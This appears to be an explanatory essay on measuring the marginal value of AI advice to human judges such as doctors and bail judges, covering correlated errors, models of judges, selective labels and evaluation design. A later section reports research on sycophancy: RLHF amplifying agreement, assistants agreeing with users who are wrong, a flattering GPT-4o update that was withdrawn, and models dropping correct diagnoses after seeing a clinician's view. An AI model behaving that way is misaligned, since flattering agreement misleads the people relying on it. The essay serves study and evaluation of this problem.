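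"Loss" is any measure of how bad a decision is, such as squared error. The marginal value can't be negative, because a judge who makes perfect use of the advice can always ignore it. It is zero for the advisor with 16 of the judge's 25 clues, although the same advisor would be very useful to someone with no clues. A high score on a standard test shows only how useful an AI would be to a person who knew nothing else.

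The marginal value of advice can also be much larger than its value alone. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%, so the two opinions together could change the treatment even if neither would alone.

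Agreement is worth a great deal in this case, but only because the AI judged independently of the doctor. If it had copied the doctor's flag, the chance of disease would still be 6.5%.

Amin and colleagues measure dependence with an *overlap coefficient*, which in their model is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses ten clues and the doctor has eight of them, the overlap is 0.8. They argue that this share stays roughly constant as AI improves, if each new model uses more clues drawn at random from the same pool. The added clues would then include some the doctor has and some she lacks, in about the same proportion as before. The overlap could change if the AI gained a new source of information, such as a sensor, or if doctors changed what they looked at.

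Even advice with some marginal value can make decisions worse if the judge misuses it. One such misuse is *correlation neglect*, which means treating advice as independent of one's own information when it isn't. A doctor who does this counts the shared evidence twice.

Suppose, for example, that a doctor's 20 clues halve the average squared error of her estimate, from 1 to 0.5. The AI has ten equally good clues, eight of which she already has. In the model, the doctor and the AI each reduce their clues to a single estimate, so she can't pick out the two new ones. If she combined the two estimates as well as possible, her average squared error would fall to 0.493. If she instead treated all ten of the AI's clues as new, it would rise to 0.528, according to the formula that Amin and colleagues derive, and she would have done better without the AI.

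In their model, AI always helps a person who neglects correlation when the overlap is below one half. Above one half, the AI does harm until it is accurate enough to help. In the example, it helps only once its information is 20% more precise than the doctor's, and by then she would do better to leave the decision to the AI.

The doctor in this model makes only one mistake, which is to give the AI the full weight that an independent source of its quality would deserve. Real people usually give advice less weight than that, a habit called egocentric discounting. When errors overlap heavily, this habit may happen to protect them from some of the harm. Relying on it would be risky, since people also tend to give advice more weight when it is labeled "AI" or "expert".

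### Errors that lean in opposite directions

To use an AI's advice perfectly, people need to know how its errors relate to their own, and they rarely know this. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a judge can gain without that knowledge. Their judge knows how good her own forecasts are. She also knows how closely they resemble the AI's, because she can ask the AI for as many forecasts as she likes. She doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts match what happens, because finding that out is slow and expensive. She wants a rule that improves on her own forecasts however close that match turns out to be.

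Such a rule exists if she can assume that the AI's forecasts have some minimum relation to the truth, and that its errors are unrelated to hers or lean in the opposite direction. Any resemblance between her forecasts and the AI's must then come from the truth. She uses her own forecast to predict the AI's. If the AI's forecast is higher than she predicted, she raises her own a little, and if it is lower, she lowers her own a little. Byun and Wilder prove that a small enough adjustment always reduces her average squared error.

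If the AI and the judge tend to err in the same direction, the similarity between their forecasts could come from shared mistakes, and it is harder to guarantee that the AI will help. The guarantee requires the AI to track the truth closely enough, and the judge's own forecasts to be noisy enough, to outweigh the overlap in their errors. An expert's precise forecasts contain little noise, so even a modest overlap removes the guarantee. She could still benefit from the AI, but she couldn't be sure of it in advance.

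Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. They used 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The errors correlated at 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments.

The figure of 0.963 probably overstates how alike people and models think, because unpredictable events make everyone's errors correlate. If two forecasters both give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 60 points, even if they reasoned well and separately. The human forecasts are also an odd set to generalize from. Their average squared error was 0.514, while answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25 on the usual scale. The survey experiments may be a better guide to how far errors overlap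 when people and models predict quantities.

Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that might make the models' errors less like people's. They asked the models to predict and correct human errors, to reason as contrarians, or to rely on different information. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments turned a positive correlation negative.

| Forecasts | Prompt | Correlation with human errors | AI's squared error | Squared error of the cautious combination |
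|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench | Contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments | Contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00490 |

On ForecastBench, the contrarian prompt halved the AI's own error, but the combined human-AI forecasts were barely better than the statistically recalibrated human forecasts alone, which scored 0.154. On the survey experiments, the same prompt made the AI less accurate but slightly improved the combined predictions. The recalibrated human predictions alone scored 0.00524. Adding the contrarian AI improved that score by about 6%, compared with 3% for the ordinary AI.

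An AI can therefore become a better advisor while becoming a worse forecaster. But this only weakly supports making an AI contrarian. The gain was small, appeared on one task, and came from a statistical rule that carefully limited the weight given to the AI's forecasts. A person who simply adopted the contrarian forecasts would have been less accurate than before.

### How people read agreement

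Agreement among several people is often good evidence. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, simulated many people of varying competence who answered independently and without a shared bias. Answers that were closer together tended to be more accurate and to come from more competent people, whatever the size of the group and however competence varied within it. Closeness was always more strongly linked to accuracy than to competence. So someone who knows nothing about a subject or the people answering can still learn something from their agreement.

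The simulations don't cover people who influence one another or share a bias, and experiments suggest that readers often overlook such connections. In the spurious-consensus study by Yaniv and colleagues, participants estimated the calories in foods, saw three other people's estimates, revised their own and could bet on the result. On half the trials, a heading on the screen stated that the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100, and on the other half that they were among those closest to the participant's own first estimate. Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes the paper's description of this method.

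Among 100 estimates there will usually be three near yours, whether you are right or wrong, so finding them is not evidence that you are right. Yet in a study by Yaniv and colleagues, advice raised participants' confidence only when it came from the estimates closest to their own. They bet on 58% of those trials, compared with 42% of the trials with random advice, although their answers were more accurate after random advice. The researchers report that participants knew how the opinions had been selected, so they could have discounted the agreement but didn't.

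People make a similar mistake with written arguments. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) showed 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same five, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Readers rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

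Citing four separate experts raised agreement by 15 points over the group that read two articles, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The readers could pick out the experts' names from a list afterwards, so they had mostly noticed the repetition.

These readers might be right to give a repeated expert more weight, since four journalists all choosing her could mean she is unusually good. Yousif and colleagues tested this with student essays about a tax policy, since students can't vet an economist, and found gains of 12 and 11 points. In another experiment, they asked people beforehand whether several articles were more believable with separate sources or with the same one. Half chose separate sources. Even among them, the repeated source raised agreement by 14 points, compared with 20 for separate sources. The 6-point difference wasn't statistically significant, but the groups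 were small, so these people may have discounted the repetition a little.

Participants discounted repeated reports from a single source much more when the articles concerned a bear on a school campus. Articles quoting several witnesses raised belief by 23 points, while several articles quoting the same witness raised it by only 4. It is easier to see that four reports of one sighting are still one sighting than to see the same thing about an economist's forecast, or about an AI's diagnosis that draws on the doctor's own notes.

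People partly discount agreement among experts who share a motive. In one experiment by Pfänder and colleagues, 199 people rated the accuracy of three experts' stock predictions on a seven-point scale. When the experts had nothing to gain, participants rated predictions that were close together 1.88 points higher than predictions far apart. When all three had invested in the stock and would profit if others believed in a particular price, the difference was still 0.89 points. Participants gave agreement roughly half as much credit in that case, although the experts' shared interest could explain all of the agreement.

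In another of their experiments, participants made no such allowance when the people giving estimates had talked at length first. They were slightly more confident in estimates that followed a discussion than in independent ones (4.03 against 3.78). Pfänder and colleagues point out that this could be sensible, because discussion often improves a group's answers. But taken with the other results, it suggests that people look for signs that advisors have a reason to mislead them and pay less attention to whether those advisors share sources. A doctor might distrust an AI if the company behind it sells the drug it recommends, but not think to ask whether the AI had learned from her own prescriptions.

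Judges can also create the dependence themselves. People asking for advice sometimes undermine their advisors' independence by sharing their own preliminary conclusions, according to an August 2026 article listed on Duke University's page on Jack B. Soll, who did much of the work on averaging.

### Learning whom to trust from agreement

Someone who works with an advisor for months can learn how good the advice is, most obviously by checking it against what happened. When outcomes are slow or unavailable, people can instead judge the advice by how often the advisor agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) shows when this works.

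If a judge is right with probability p and an independent advisor with probability q, then on a yes-or-no question they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

As long as the judge does better than chance, a more accurate advisor agrees with her more often. A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree in 62% of cases with an independent advisor who is right 80% of the time, and in 54% of cases with one who is right 60% of the time. If she took agreement for accuracy, she would underestimate both advisors but rank them correctly. She can assess them better by giving more weight to agreement on questions where she was sure of her answer.

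In the first experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, heard from one of four computer-generated advisors and then answered again. Half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The advisors' answers were independent of the participants'. People rated the more accurate advisors higher, with no reliable difference between those who heard the tone and those who didn't.

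The second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. The program kept participants at about 70% correct and set each advisor's chance of agreeing separately for right and wrong first answers. The table gives the expected results over 100 decisions, 30 of which the participant gets wrong without advice.

| Advisor | Accuracy | Agreement | Participant's errors opposed | Participant's correct answers opposed |
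|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agrees often | 80% | 80% | 15 | 5 |
| Accurate, agrees less | 80% | 60% | 25 | 15 |
| Inaccurate, agrees often | 60% | 80% | 5 | 15 |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 60% | 60% | 15 | 25 |

The accurate advisor who agrees often is the one from the earlier example with 15% shared errors. In every hundred decisions, the accurate advisor who agrees less catches ten more of the participant's mistakes than that advisor does. The inaccurate advisor who agrees often catches only five in total.

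Among another 46 participants, those without feedback gave higher competence ratings to advisors who agreed with them more often, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. Accuracy did have a small effect on how far the advice changed their answers, so they had picked up some information about accuracy that their ratings didn't show. Those with feedback relied mainly on accuracy, but they too gave higher ratings to advisors who agreed with them more, even when the feedback showed that the advisors were equally accurate.

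In the third experiment, all the advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often overall. One tended to agree when the participant was confident, as somebody with the same biases would, and another when the participant was unsure. Participants who received feedback rated the advisor who agreed when they were confident as less competent than the one who agreed when they were unsure. Without feedback, the order reversed, though the difference was no longer statistically reliable.

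Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of people who learned to trust one another in this way. Members came to trust the more accurate people in the group when everyone's judgments were independent. But when some members shared a bias and nobody received feedback, those members came to trust one another and distrust everyone else.

These experiments used simple judgments about dots, and participants got feedback within seconds or not at all. A doctor usually learns about only some of the tumours she missed, often months later. The less feedback she gets, the more her trust in an AI will depend on how often it agrees with her, and an AI trained to predict her decisions will agree with her very often.

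## What an advisor trained on human decisions can add

An AI trained only on a doctor's past decisions has no medical knowledge that she lacks. It can still decide better than she does, because she isn't perfectly consistent. Tiredness, hurry or a difficult conversation with her last patient can change her decision about the next one. These influences vary from case to case, so a simple model fitted to thousands of her decisions mostly averages them out and keeps her usual way of weighing the evidence.

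Psychologists showed this with very simple models. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had each read the personality-test results of 861 psychiatric patients. Each patient had 11 test scores and a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only the scores and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

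The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31. Goldberg found that 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Most of this advantage remained in a harder test, in which he fitted the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest. The models were then more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. However, the gains in correlation were small, at most 0.07 for any psychologist.

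### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the result with an equation from research on the *lens model*, the psychologist Egon Brunswik's account of how people judge things they can't observe directly. People see cues, such as test scores, and use them to infer the truth. Researchers fit two weighted sums to the same cues, one to predict the truth and one to predict the judge's decisions. The judge's accuracy is then

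accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- **Accuracy** is the correlation between the judge's decisions and the truth.
- **G**, the knowledge match, is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives each cue about the importance it deserves.
- **Re**, the predictability of the task, is how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the truth.
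- **Rs**, the judge's consistency, is how closely her decisions follow her own weighted sum.
- **C**, the residual correlation, is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from her usual policy in the right direction, for example because she has information that isn't among the cues.

The two square roots are the sizes of the unexplained parts. A model of the judge follows her policy perfectly, so its consistency is 1 and the second term of the equation is zero. Its accuracy is therefore G × Re.

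For example, a judge might have a knowledge match of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.75 in a task with a predictability of 0.8. If her departures from her usual policy are pure noise, C is zero and her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. The model of her has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The next table also shows what happens if she has some knowledge that the model lacks.

| Residual correlation | Judge alone | Model of the judge | Best combination | Best weight on the model |
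|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 53% |

The judge becomes more accurate than her model at a residual correlation of about 0.45. Even at 0.5, she would be most accurate if she moved slightly more than halfway towards the model whenever they differ, because her departures still contain a lot of noise. The "best combination" column relies on her departures being unrelated to the model's predictions. At a residual correlation of 0.3, the departures have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 with the truth, so the best mixture of the two has a correlation of √(0.72² + 0.18²), or 0.74.

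A model of the judge can help only because real judges use their information unevenly. The judge in the earlier example used her clues perfectly, so the advisor who had 16 of her 25 clues was worthless to her.

The psychologists in Goldberg's study had an average residual correlation of 0.08, which is unsurprising because they saw only the 11 scores. A doctor who has examined the patient may know far more than her hospital's records contain.

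### How much of the judge's skill the model needs

Goldberg and others thought the models worked by separating a judge's sound policy from her erratic use of it. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of this idea. If the judge's weights contain real expertise, they should predict better than weights chosen at random. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan generated 10,000 models with random weights for each of five datasets. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that higher grades, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

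| What people predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values the experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

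The models predicted better than the judges every time, but random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights did better. So most of the improvement came from adding up the same cues in the same way for everyone. The experts contributed their knowledge of which cues mattered and in which direction. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding information and bad at combining it.

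A hospital should therefore compare an AI trained on its doctors' decisions with a much cruder method, such as a checklist that gives one point for each warning sign. If the checklist does as well, the AI has learned little from the doctors beyond what they could have quickly written down.

Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their models. When Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some financial ratios with very lopsided distributions, 72% of the models beat the officers. The result can evidently depend on how well someone builds the model.

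Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined theory with results from many studies and concluded that replacing judges with models of their own judgments, usually called "bootstrapping", would improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. If so, the method would be safe to use without any record of outcomes, which is when it is most useful.

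Later evidence also favors the models on average, but suggests more caution when the judges are experts. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' mean accuracy was 0.55, and their models' was 0.64. The models' advantage was 0.11 for novices, 0.05 for people with some training and only 0.01 for experts. The average residual correlation was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, so experts apparently had more knowledge that a weighted sum of the recorded cues left out.

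Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from the lens model equation and acknowledge that a proper test would use new cases. Many of the laboratory tasks also gave people nothing useful beyond the cues, which favours the models. The version published the following year, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different collection of 249 tasks from 86 papers. Kaufmann and colleagues (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, object that earlier meta-analyses didn't properly correct for problems such as measurement error, which may have biased their estimates. The near-zero advantage over experts, which is the figure that matters most for a hospital, is therefore only a rough estimate.

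### Slips and private knowledge

An advisor of this kind objects when the judge departs from her usual policy. Suppose the doctor normally orders a CT scan for a heavy smoker with a shadow on the X-ray, but today she doesn't, and her AI recommends one. She may have overlooked the smoking history at the end of a long shift, in which case the objection is useful. Or she may know that the patient had a scan at another hospital last week, which nobody has entered in the records. The AI can't distinguish these cases, but the doctor usually can if she asks herself why she decided differently.

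Which explanation is more common depends on the setting and can only be determined from outcomes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied New York City bail judges, who decide whether defendants go home or wait in jail until trial. A model trained to predict the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves. Something, perhaps their mood or a defendant's appearance, made the judges depart from their usual policy, and on the whole it misled them. These were experienced professionals who saw the defendants in person, so direct contact doesn't guarantee useful private knowledge.

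The AI also copies consistent errors, so it can't correct them. If the doctor habitually prescribes too low a dose, the AI will recommend that dose too, and it will object when she happens to prescribe the right one.

A more powerful model may be a worse advisor. Goldberg's weighted sums were too simple to reproduce the mistakes a psychologist made on a bad day. If developers gave an AI the time of day, the length of the doctor's shift and the number of patients waiting, it could learn to predict her mistakes and would then agree with them. It would be less useful to her even though it predicted her decisions more accurately. Developers could avoid this by giving the AI only information about the patient.

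### Learning from many experts

A model trained on many specialists' decisions can correct some of the doctor's consistent errors if the specialists don't share those errors. If most specialists prescribe a higher dose than she does, the model will recommend the higher dose every time.

Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist. A model fitted to the average reached 0.33. Modelling no longer helped because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But the model was more practical, because 29 psychologists can't rate every new patient.

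One of the psychologists would have been a better choice than the whole group. The best individual's model reached 0.43, close to the 0.46 of the best possible weighted sum, but Goldberg found no way to identify that person without the diagnoses. Agreement with the group didn't show who was best, because models of people close to the group average performed about as well as the group, while models of people further from it were either much better or much worse. A hospital that trains an AI on its most typical specialist therefore avoids the worst models but also misses the best.

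Cronbach and Gleser, whom Goldberg quotes, had already pointed out that combining several people's judgments cancels their individual quirks but not a mistaken belief they all share about some piece of evidence. A model trained on those judgments will reproduce the mistake. A doctor who trained at the same school as the specialists probably shares some of their mistaken beliefs, and the model can't correct those.

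### Learning from what happened

Training on outcomes can correct errors that every expert makes. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn in which specialists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The specialists recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. But when Einhorn fitted a model of survival time to the recorded features, it did predict survival. A model trained on the severity ratings instead of survival time would probably have been useless, because the ratings lost the information in the features.

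Human decisions often determine which outcomes anyone sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where researchers can observe whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge released them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the same problem, which also affects medicine. A doctor quickly finds out about a tumour in patients she sends for a scan, but perhaps never in those she sends home.

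Suppose that 100 defendants look identical on paper. A bail judge meets them, releases the 60 who seem reliable and jails the other 40. Six of those released miss their court date, and 16 of those jailed would have missed theirs. The true rate of missed court dates for the whole group is 22%, but an AI trained on the people released learns a rate of 10%. It will then object when the judge jails someone from this group, because its training data contain only the people the judge had good reason to trust.

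Developers sometimes fill the gap by assuming, for example, that none of the patients the doctor left unscanned had a tumour. This makes the problem worse, because the AI then learns that the patients she tends not to scan are healthy. The developers are again training it partly on her decisions, although they think they are training it on outcomes.

Kleinberg and colleagues found a better way around the problem. Some bail judges are stricter than others, and the courts assign cases to them more or less at random, so each sees a similar mix of defendants. The researchers took the people released by lenient judges, whose outcomes after release were known, and had an algorithm trained on outcomes choose which of them to jail until the share released matched that of a stricter judge. The algorithm's choices led to better results than the stricter judge's. In a simulation of the whole system,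 it could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

The simulation compares the algorithm with the bail judges on a single goal, but a judge may also care whether the defendant has a job or young children. Such a judge would sometimes release a riskier person on purpose. The simulation also measures what would happen if the algorithm made the decisions, but judges who received its recommendations as advice could ignore them.

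When human decisions are inconsistent, the training data can also include outcomes for options that people usually reject. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2018) studied a company that used an algorithm trained on its past hiring decisions to choose which applicants to interview. In a field experiment, the algorithm's candidates were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive a job offer than those chosen by human screeners. Many of the gains came from unusual candidates, such as people without an elite college degree or an employee referral.

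Human screeners had tended to reject such people, but they let a few through, which gave the company a record of how those few performed at interview. Cowgill argues that an algorithm can learn to correct a bias only if the people who produced the data were inconsistent enough to leave such exceptions. If the screeners had rejected every applicant without an elite degree, the data would have contained no evidence that any of them were good. Inconsistency can therefore make a judge's records more useful for training, even though it makes her decisions less accurate.

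### Learning what the judge has missed

An AI trained on outcomes may still mostly repeat what the doctor has already taken into account. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) train a language model to report only what an existing decision leaves out. In one task, a vision model estimates the risk of heart problems from a chest X-ray, and the language model lists findings from the radiologist's written report that should change the estimate.

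The training has four steps:

1. A language model reads all the reports, draws up a list of possible findings and marks which ones appear in each report.
2. A statistical model estimates how the true outcome depends on those findings and on the existing recommendation.
3. For each training case, the researchers select the smallest set of findings that most improves the best possible decision over the recommendation alone. The language model learns to reproduce these sets.
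4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the language model in proportion to how much its findings improve that decision.

The language model gets no reward for a finding that isn't in the report. If the report has nothing to add, the model gets the full reward for listing no findings and no reward for listing any. This removes the incentive to find fault with every recommendation.

The reward closely resembles the marginal value of advice, but it measures improvement over the judge's decision rather than over everything she knows. A reminder about a smoking history that she had read and forgotten would therefore count. Guo and colleagues note that the method also works when the same person makes the initial and final decisions, so a hospital could apply it to the doctor's own first diagnosis.

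One test of whether the method finds the right information used a recommendation designed to ignore two findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. On a scale where 1 means finding everything that is missing and nothing else, the model scored 0.67 with the training and 0.42 without it.

In one experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and the verdict of one demographic group of earlier raters. People were right 49.8% of the time with no further help and 60.9% of the time when they also saw the trained model's findings. When they instead saw another model's direct prediction of the answer, they were right 48.2% of the time, even though these predictions contained at least as much useful information. People evidently made better use of a specific reason than of a prediction alone, although the experiment covered only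 28 conversations.

The study is weaker evidence about correcting human error than these results suggest. The "right" answer in the toxicity task was the majority vote of all the raters, and in a second task, reviewing scientific papers, it was a human editor's decision. In both, the AI learned to add information about other people's decisions that one source had missed. Only the heart task used a physical measurement, from blood tests. Two physicians reviewed six of its cases between them and judged most of the findings relevant, but nobody measured whether their diagnoses improved. One physician also noticed that the model had missed a patient's history of heart trouble.

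The method needs outcomes too, so it has the same problem when nobody sees them. The doctor will also change as she uses the AI. Once she has learned to check for a finding, the AI should stop mentioning it, so somebody has to keep retraining it on her recent decisions.

### Learning from approval

Training chat assistants on people's ratings can make them more likely to agree with users. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers raters will prefer, then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters even slightly favour answers that support the user's view, this adjustment can give the assistant a strong tendency to agree.

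Suppose agreeable answers win 55% of comparisons against corrections that are equally good in other ways. A standard reward model converts this into a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In a common form of training, the odds of an agreeable answer then rise by a factor of

e^(reward gap / β)

where β determines how closely the assistant must stay to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, and an assistant that used to agree half the time will now agree 88% of the time. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this kind of amplification in general. What matters in their account is whether answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than answers that don't.

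Researchers suspected early on that training on human ratings could encourage sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported sycophancy in five AI assistants and evidence that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become conspicuously flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

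More recent work suggests that ratings are only part of the explanation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings. They separated appropriate agreement, such as confirming a correct claim, from agreement with a claim that needed correcting. In the collection with the strongest effect, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the collection with the weakest effect, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%.

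Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made invalid moral claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. But raters in Community Alignment, a project that recruited people in five countries to study their differing values, slightly favoured the less agreeable answer to such claims.

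Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the simple explanation that people teach AI to flatter because they like flattery. Their data weaken that explanation, but they didn't train any models on the ratings, and the amplification formula shows why a small preference for flattery could still matter. They also point out that an assistant trained mostly on users who are right may learn that agreement in general earns rewards.

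Their second experiment replaced human raters with an AI that graded answers according to written instructions. They chose 20 desirable qualities likely to cause trouble, including supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write the grading instructions for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony still rewarded answers that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on instructions that favoured the opposite quality. Qualities picked at random produced differences in both directions. So the risk comes from both what users like and how developers define a good quality.

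The largest effect came from information about the user and required no further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a question with or without a one-paragraph profile of the person asking. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference. A long conversation between the profile and the question reduced the effect, whether the conversation was technical or personal. The people in the profiles were invented, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are to a profile, and the effect with real users could be larger or smaller.

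An AI advisor designed for one particular doctor needs information about what she has decided, or how she usually decides, to point out what she has missed. But a chat assistant with similar information about its user becomes more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Guo and colleagues gave their model the existing decision in every case and rewarded it only for improving on that decision. A hospital can't expect the same result if it gives a chat assistant a file on the doctor's habits without changing what the assistant is rewarded for.

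## Scoring an advisor by the decisions it improves

An AI advisor can agree with its users, please them and predict their choices without improving a single decision. To find out whether it improves any, a hospital needs a test with five steps:

1. The judge records her unaided decision.
2. The advisor gives its view without having seen that decision.
3. The judge reads the advice and records her final decision.
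4. Someone establishes the right answer without relying on the judge or the advisor.
5. The hospital compares the final decisions with those of the judge alone and the AI alone.

### Why each step is needed

Measuring what an AI changed requires a record of the unaided decision, so Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an initial decision. The final decision can't replace that record because the AI's advice may have influenced it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved on average about halfway towards an AI's estimate, whether or not it was better than their own.

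Having doctors write down an answer before they consult an AI seems to lower their scores only modestly, though it might make them less willing to change that answer. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who consulted an AI before giving their own opinion scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who consulted it afterwards scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant.

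The advisor must not see the judge's decision, because it may repeat that decision. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to eight language models in 21 configurations, with and without a clinician's reasoning. They told the models to do their own analysis in both conditions. The models listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs when they had not seen them and in 93.5% when they had.

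The models included the right diagnosis 20.4 points more often than they did alone when the clinician's list contained it, and 5.4 points less often on average when the list didn't, with a significant fall in 14 of the 21 configurations. An AI that sees a good doctor's decisions can therefore score well by repeating them, but it drops some of its correct objections when the doctor is wrong. Records can also reveal the doctor's opinion to the AI, as with an X-ray request for "suspected pneumonia".

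Some advisors, such as the COMPLLLM model that Guo and colleagues trained to report what a decision leaves out, need the human's decision as an input. A hospital can still score such an advisor by its marginal value, because that measure excludes information already in the decision.

If the hospital doesn't record the doctor's final decision, it can learn how much the advice could have helped, but not how much it did. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) points out that the usual arrangement leaves the person to work out which advice is accurate. Amin and colleagues express the actual benefit as the marginal value of the advice minus the loss from using it imperfectly. A hospital that records only final accuracy can't separate the two, so it won't know whether to improve the AI or the way doctors use it.

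The most damaging shortcut in scoring an advisor is to treat human decisions as the right answers. If an AI advising a doctor is scored against her decisions, its accuracy is just its rate of agreement with her. It could score 100% by copying her, and it would lose marks each time it corrected one of her mistakes.

Labels from other doctors are better, but they cause the same problem if the AI shares those doctors' mistakes. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives an example in which 10% of the labels are wrong. A perfect classifier scores 90% against them, but so does a classifier that repeats every wrong label and makes mistakes on another 10% of cases, even though it is right only 80% of the time. The score alone can't distinguish the two, and an AI trained on similar labels is likely to share their errors.

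Scoring against real outcomes avoids this problem, but the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, 2023) observes that people reason about something broad, such as whether a patient has a disease, while models predict whatever label the data contain. If the label is "readmitted within 30 days", an AI that rightly objects to sending a patient home will be marked wrong when the patient is readmitted somewhere else and the data don't record it.

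To save money, a hospital might find out the correct answer only in cases where the doctor and the AI disagree. This is enough to count useful and harmful disagreements, but it misses the errors that the doctor and the AI share. The hospital could estimate how common those errors are by also checking a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

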